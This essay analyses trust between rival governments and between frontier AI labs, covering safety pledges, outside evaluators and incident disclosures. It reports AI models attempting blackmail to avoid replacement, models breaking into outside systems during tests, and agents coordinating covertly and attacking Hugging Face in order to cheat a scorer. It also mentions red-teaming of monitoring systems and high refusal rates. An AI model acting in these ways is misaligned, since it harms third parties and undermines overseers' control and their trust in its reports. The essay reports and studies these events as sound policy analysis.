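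Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". That goes beyond their data, because their long-run estimate extends a curve fitted to four rounds of recovery. Some of the lasting harm may also come from losing money rather than from being deceived, because the false promises persuaded more people to pass their money in round two, and the deceived participants therefore lost it more often. This explanation is less likely, though, because participants who had trusted early tended to recover faster.

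The researchers estimated that a partner who lied would have earned about $4 more per round at first and $2 to $3 less per round later. Lying is therefore profitable for someone who expects the relationship to be short. Lies told to benefit the other person can increase trust, as Schweitzer and a co-author found in a later paper, *Prosocial Lies*, but lies about treaty violations are rarely told for that reason.

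### Why Krasnoyarsk was different

Deception alone does not decide whether trust can be repaired. The damage from Krasnoyarsk was repairable even though the Soviet government lied about the radar for six years and admitted a deliberate violation, which did not help the accountant's reputation in the experiments. The experiments do suggest why Gorbachev's earlier offers failed. After years of false statements, another promise about how the Soviet Union would use the radar had little credibility.

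The Americans could watch the radar's demolition by satellite. Yeltsin was at least as frank about biological weapons as Shevardnadze had been about the radar, but he had nothing comparable to show. A laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and the most important laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that a government confessing to a breach is now trustworthy. If 80% of trustworthy governments and 20% of untrustworthy ones would demolish an expensive radar, officials who see the demolition should raise their estimate to 50%. An announcement that some laboratories have closed is easier to fake. If 80% of trustworthy governments and 70% of untrustworthy ones would make that announcement, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

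The Soviet Union also had little to lose by giving up the radar. It had never finished building it, and Gorbachev badly wanted the treaty that the radar was holding up. Russia's leaders had less reason to scrap the 9M729 missile in 2019, because their army had already deployed it and they had no prospect of a new agreement that they wanted more than the missile.

It is less clear that the demolition restored American trust. Pasechnik defected in the same month that Shevardnadze confessed, and American and British leaders soon knew that Gorbachev's government was hiding a far larger breach than the one it had just admitted. They raised it with him in private and kept negotiating on nuclear weapons. START would have extensive inspections, so they did not need to believe that Gorbachev was honest about everything. After Krasnoyarsk, the two countries mainly repaired their ability to make agreements.

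### Students and governments

Students in these experiments took a few minutes to decide, alone, whether to trust a stranger with a few dollars. Governments employ people to remember old betrayals and look for new ones, which should make trust slower to recover. But they also can't walk away from a nuclear-armed rival, so they may cooperate again while they still distrust it. Schweitzer's participants could keep their $6, so handing it over was a fairly good sign of trust. A government that signs a new treaty may just dislike the alternative more.

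Schweitzer's participants also saw what their partner did in every round, even when they had refused to pass him any money. The researchers acknowledge that this made trust easier to recover. In the biological weapons case, the breach ended the visits that could have shown whether Russia had changed. A rival that can no longer be observed may be honest for years without regaining trust. That is a reason to keep some inspection or exchange going after a breach, even when it feels like rewarding cheating.

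The partner in an experiment also stays the same person, whereas governments change leaders. A new leader can disown a lie more believably than the one who told it. Shevardnadze was confessing to a decision that the Soviet leadership had made under Leonid Brezhnev, years before Gorbachev took power. But new leaders can also repudiate old promises. Biden had been vice president when the United States made the deal with Iran and wanted to return to it, so Iran's negotiators did not need an apology from him. They needed a commitment from his successor, which he could not make.

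## What have frontier AI labs done to earn each other's trust?

The chief executive of an AI lab can't fully bind a successor, just as Biden could not bind the next American president. Competitors therefore learn more from a lab's past actions than from its promises. By early December 2026, the frontier AI labs had done a few things that bear on trust between them and promised several more, and three were reportedly planning a joint standards body.

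| Step | Status | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information | Done in 2025 | Warnings about threats and flaws, if other members send them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | Done once, in 2025 | How the other company's public models behave in tests |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Promised in September 2026, begun in October | The evaluators' conclusions, but little of their best evidence |
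| Limits on the pace of AI development | Proposed in September and November 2026 | What a company says it would accept |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promised in September 2026 | Very little, because six very different companies signed it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Reported as planned | Nothing yet |

### Who hears about an accident

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and worrying capabilities, for example in biology or hacking.

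Based on von Hippel's model of know-how trading, members will probably be most willing to share warnings about tricks that get past a model's safeguards. These tricks often work on other companies' models too, so a warning is valuable to whoever receives it, and the sender gains little from secrecy. A warning about a new capability is riskier for the sender, because it can reveal how good an unreleased model is. The Forum has published little about how often its members send warnings, so outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works.

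California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither law requires companies to warn their competitors. California's definition mostly covers events that cause death or injury or make a catastrophe more likely, so it may not cover many of the incidents that labs disclosed in 2026, which hurt nobody. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

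### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27. Each company used the other's ordinary developer interface, and each relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
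| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Tests** | Flattering users, helping with misuse, preserving itself, whistleblowing and undermining oversight | Putting developers' instructions ahead of users', resisting attempts to get around safeguards, inventing facts and scheming |
| **Good results** | Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | The Claude models did well at following the right instructions |
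| **Bad results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse | The Claude models resisted attacks on their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused to answer up to 70% of questions in the tests for invented facts |

Anthropic also found that every model it studied, including its own, would sometimes try to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

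The companies took only a small risk, because anyone with an account could already test these models. Beyond that access, they relaxed safeguards and agreed to let a competitor publish whatever it found. Anthropic said that two of OpenAI's models did at least as well as its own. This is mild evidence of honesty, since a company that wanted to embarrass its rival could have chosen or described its tests differently.

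The results are a poor guide to which company is safer. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so some of the differences may come from the tests. The test situations were artificial, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the results came out. The exercise also couldn't show either company what the other does when an unreleased model fails a test, which is what the two labs in the opening example would most want to know when deciding whether to delay a release. Neither company appears to have published a second round.

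### Amodei's proposals

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
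2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 23 Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Such statements require little sacrifice. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A delay would usually require more sacrifice, but Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private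 investors at the time.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, much as Osgood's GRIT recommends. It announced that the access had begun on October 15, about five weeks after the essay. Its competitors therefore have at least one recent example of Anthropic keeping a public promise.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow development at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On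 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Amodei's support for legislation is some evidence of good faith, because a company that planned to cheat on a voluntary slowdown would have less reason to want a law that could punish it. But a company near the front may also favor a slowdown to keep its lead. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may reassure investors in the leading companies, but companies trying to catch up could reasonably read it as a plan to keep them behind.

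Amodei also has a theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", of how one company can improve its rivals' behavior even when the companies distrust each other. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, losing good engineers makes it less profitable to neglect safety.

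Mowshowitz sees two problems with it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think will please their new employer, and so mislead the other companies about what matters in hiring. More seriously, Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its competitors to build powerful AI faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Competitors can verify some of those sacrifices, but they can't easily tell how much Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

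### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. These evaluators can see such material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

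According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside.

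Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those rules don't address friendship, but METR's published work suggests that its staff are not too friendly with Anthropic to criticize it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent have legal authority, and INPO had the NRC's backing. METR can publish a complaint, but it can't shut anything down, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

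### What METR found

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims for a year before its staff got desks at the company. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and acknowledged that their methods would not catch a company trying to fool them.

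In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. It did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its questions and their framing.

METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The first covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".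 They had read only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, though it did neither.

The second part covered automated research, and METR had much better access for it. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people there and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models.

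METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
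| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and that results on tasks with clear answers may be weak evidence about messier work.

The access also showed how the public version of Anthropic's August report differed from the private one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from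 one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

Anthropic had set itself a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR published the review on November 5. Five days later, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to announce this anyway.

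Preparing to give outside evaluators access helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems in three cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to show the evaluator METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Automated filters flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

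A company with something to hide could have kept quiet about the fourth case or given METR a different batch. Anthropic's disclosure was also useful to its competitors. All four tests came from the same outside supplier, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Any lab that buys or builds similar tests could check them for the same mistake.

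### Do these reviews reassure rivals?

METR's reviews mainly address the public's question of whether Anthropic's current models are likely to cause a catastrophe. Competitors have some interest in the answer too, because an accident at one lab could lead to strict laws for all of them. But a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic would also slow down.

The November assessment could easily make competitors more nervous. They learned from it that Anthropic was speeding up and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. If they conclude that Anthropic is about to pull ahead for good, they have less reason to expect it to value their future cooperation.

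Redactions make it harder for rival labs to trust each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers", so it kept the details from other labs because they are competitors. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where a state can't prove how many weapons it has without showing its enemy where to strike.

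Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions and say whether they affected the evidence for its conclusions, and METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures make it harder to use redactions to mislead. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, so competitors who would have interpreted it differently can't challenge METR's reading.

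A competitor could still rely on METR without relying on Anthropic, as long as METR treats every lab alike. METR has started to do so. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. METR's list of updates includes no comparable work inside Google, Meta or xAI, and its work at OpenAI was much narrower than its assessment at Anthropic.

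An evaluator who works at several labs also carries secrets between them, as Levandowski allegedly did between Waymo and Uber. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But METR becomes a more valuable target for spies as it learns more about each lab.

Even with full access, it would be difficult to measure the pace of progress precisely enough to enforce a limit. Suppose the labs agreed not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the old rate. METR's main estimate would put Anthropic over the limit at 1.9, but the confidence interval begins at 1.5, and other methods give figures as low as 1.1. Anthropic could claim it had complied, and METR could not prove otherwise. The waiting period in Amodei's November essay would be easier to check, because an evaluator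 inside the company could see when it began using a new model to develop the model's successor. The labs would still have to agree on which models were strong enough to count.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

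1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

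The Accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The main problem for a rival is who signed the Accord. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed an earlier White House plan for a body that would have regulated AI jointly with the industry, according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. If the Accord suits them as well as it suits Amodei, a rival can't tell from a signature whether a company wants outside control.

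Carrying out the agreement would be more informative than signing it. The third layer requires less than Anthropic has already done, since annual visits from an auditor could satisfy it. But a careless company would rather avoid hiring a demanding auditor and giving its board bad news in writing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The American and Soviet navies' annual meetings suggest that this could be the most useful part of the agreement, if the companies use the meetings to review actual incidents.

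### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on a body of their own, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create an organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on the idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

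According to Li, the authority would certify auditors, support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and spell out how labs should meet their voluntary commitments. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, as a US government center already does. They did not expect it to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, though it could cover them if their models became capable enough. Critics see it as a club that would write rules for everyone else, and the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel".

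The planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. If she took the job, she would advise a body that decides whether evaluators such as METR are fit to audit the labs. The planners hadn't yet approached everyone on their list, so this may never arise.

The plan is some evidence of trust between the three companies, whose staff have had to discuss how they test models and handle accidents. But the companies also had a reason to cooperate that had little to do with trust, since by Li's account the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such body would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to worries about risk.

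The companies modeled their planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the labs first wanted federal oversight too, but gave it up when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the authority would look more like Responsible Care in its early years, when chemical companies could ignore the program's codes and keep their membership. FINRA can ban a broker from the industry, but the companies have not said what their authority could do to a lab that broke its rules.

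## What has made frontier AI labs distrust each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies planning the standards authority, are separate because their leaders disagreed about how to run a company. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020, and they founded Anthropic the next year. Amodei has since said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

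The heads of these labs therefore judge each other partly on what they saw as colleagues. Others have fallen out with OpenAI's Sam Altman. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave. OpenAI then hired a law firm, which concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required it to remove him.

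### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. He wanted them to pay a charitable trust $134 billion or $150 billion, depending on the report. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. He complains that nobody ruled on the substance, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

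He is right about that, so competitors learned little from the verdict about whether OpenAI's leaders keep their promises. The lawsuit is also weak evidence of what Musk believes, since a company can gain by tying up a rival in court even if it thinks the rival is honest.

### Engineers who change employers

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the money wasn't a simple signing bonus. After several researchers left OpenAI, its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

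The researchers were free to leave, and California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But Meta had also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for several labs, and hired its chief executive. Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale. OpenAI did stop, though it said it had begun to withdraw earlier. Scale promised to protect its customers' data. A lawsuit can slow a competitor, whereas giving up a supplier is inconvenient and does little to slow one, so Google's reaction is probably better evidence of distrust.

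xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. In the order, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes, she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI then added a claim that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his previous work. Lin dismissed the case for good in June. She reasoned that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

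In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, notes that Lin thought the complaint described at most the passive receipt of information, which federal law does not count as misappropriation. That reasoning addresses the legal claim, but it may not reassure other labs. As in Waymo's dispute with Uber, a company that loses an engineer worries about what the engineer knows, whether or not the new employer asks for it.

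A company accused of taking trade secrets may make a similar accusation itself. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets that July. In October, OpenAI told the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate before deciding whether to file a counterclaim.

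### Access and copying

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that companies throughout the industry test each other's models, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for comparisons and safety tests.

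Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the safety tests they had run on each other's models. They could cooperate on safety while quarreling over coding because the safety tests revealed less that a competitor could use. For example, OpenAI could learn little about building a better coding product by testing whether Claude would blackmail a simulated operator.

American labs have also accused Chinese competitors of unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers replied that September, in material published with their *Nature* paper, that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages they collected contained some text from OpenAI's models.

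In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The companies did not at first respond to reporters. Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it identified the account holders or what they did with Claude's answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of the data for a frontier model, though they could help teach it a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to explain as ordinary testing.

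Critics replied that American labs had also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which makes its complaint less sympathetic but isn't evidence that the complaint is false.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened published safety commitments, partly because of what competitors might do:

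| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures can't keep up (2023) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its safety recommendations for the industry (2026) |
| OpenAI | "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" (2023) | "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (2025) |

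In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. In May 2025 Anthropic still promised to pause training when a model needed stronger security than the company had, but by then a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

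Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
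- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then match or exceed their safeguards.

Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which one competitor is careless, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. It also acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

OpenAI put more conditions on its own clause, saying that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

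Clauses that let a lab drop a promise if its competitors are not careful can spread distrust even if nobody cheats. Suppose a lab's managers think each competitor has a 90% chance of being careful, and they will keep a burdensome promise only if they are at least 75% sure that all of them are. With two competitors they are 81% sure and keep the promise, but with four they are only 66% sure and drop it, even though they trust each competitor just as much. The other labs then have one more competitor that is not bound by a promise, which gives them more reason to drop their own if their pledges contain similar clauses.

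Conditional pledges still have merits. A company that wouldn't wait alone is more honest if it says so, and tit for tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, is a conditional rule. But tit for tat works because each player sees what the other just did. OpenAI's clause comes close to providing that visibility, since it depends on a public release and requires a public announcement. Anthropic's depends on evidence about models that competitors may not have released, so it will be hard to apply without outside evaluators at every lab.

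Anthropic changed its policy openly, so it withdrew from a commitment rather than breaching it. A review by the research institute GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company dropped its pause commitment without lowering any existing safeguards. But like the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, the change made later promises less credible to some observers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety pledges worthless. They had reason to rely on the pause commitment, which Anthropic had described in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the whole policy.

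Anthropic (2026) credits its first policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If that is right, its competitors may also copy the later, weaker version.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

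The dates come mostly from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, but their leaders don't know about the message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
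| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert, and staff trace the attack to its own models |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent". But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that he also wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense.

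The outside investigators were two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, but they wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions.

The independent firms mainly studied what the agents did between July 7 and 13. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope. Competitors therefore have only OpenAI's word for why the warning signs in May didn't reach the right people and for how well it has fixed the problem. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

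### Later disclosures

On July 28 OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents, which made the attack on Hugging Face look isolated, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). In August, however, OpenAI reported that agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

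OpenAI may not have searched far enough by July 28. But competitors can't easily tell an incomplete search from a misleading statement, so an early reassurance that turns out to be wrong can damage trust nearly as much as a lie.

OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which raises a similar doubt. Late detection explains most of the delay, but not at least the last ten days of it. Australia's prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

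Other labs had similar problems. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four break-ins. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Does admitting an accident raise or lower trust?

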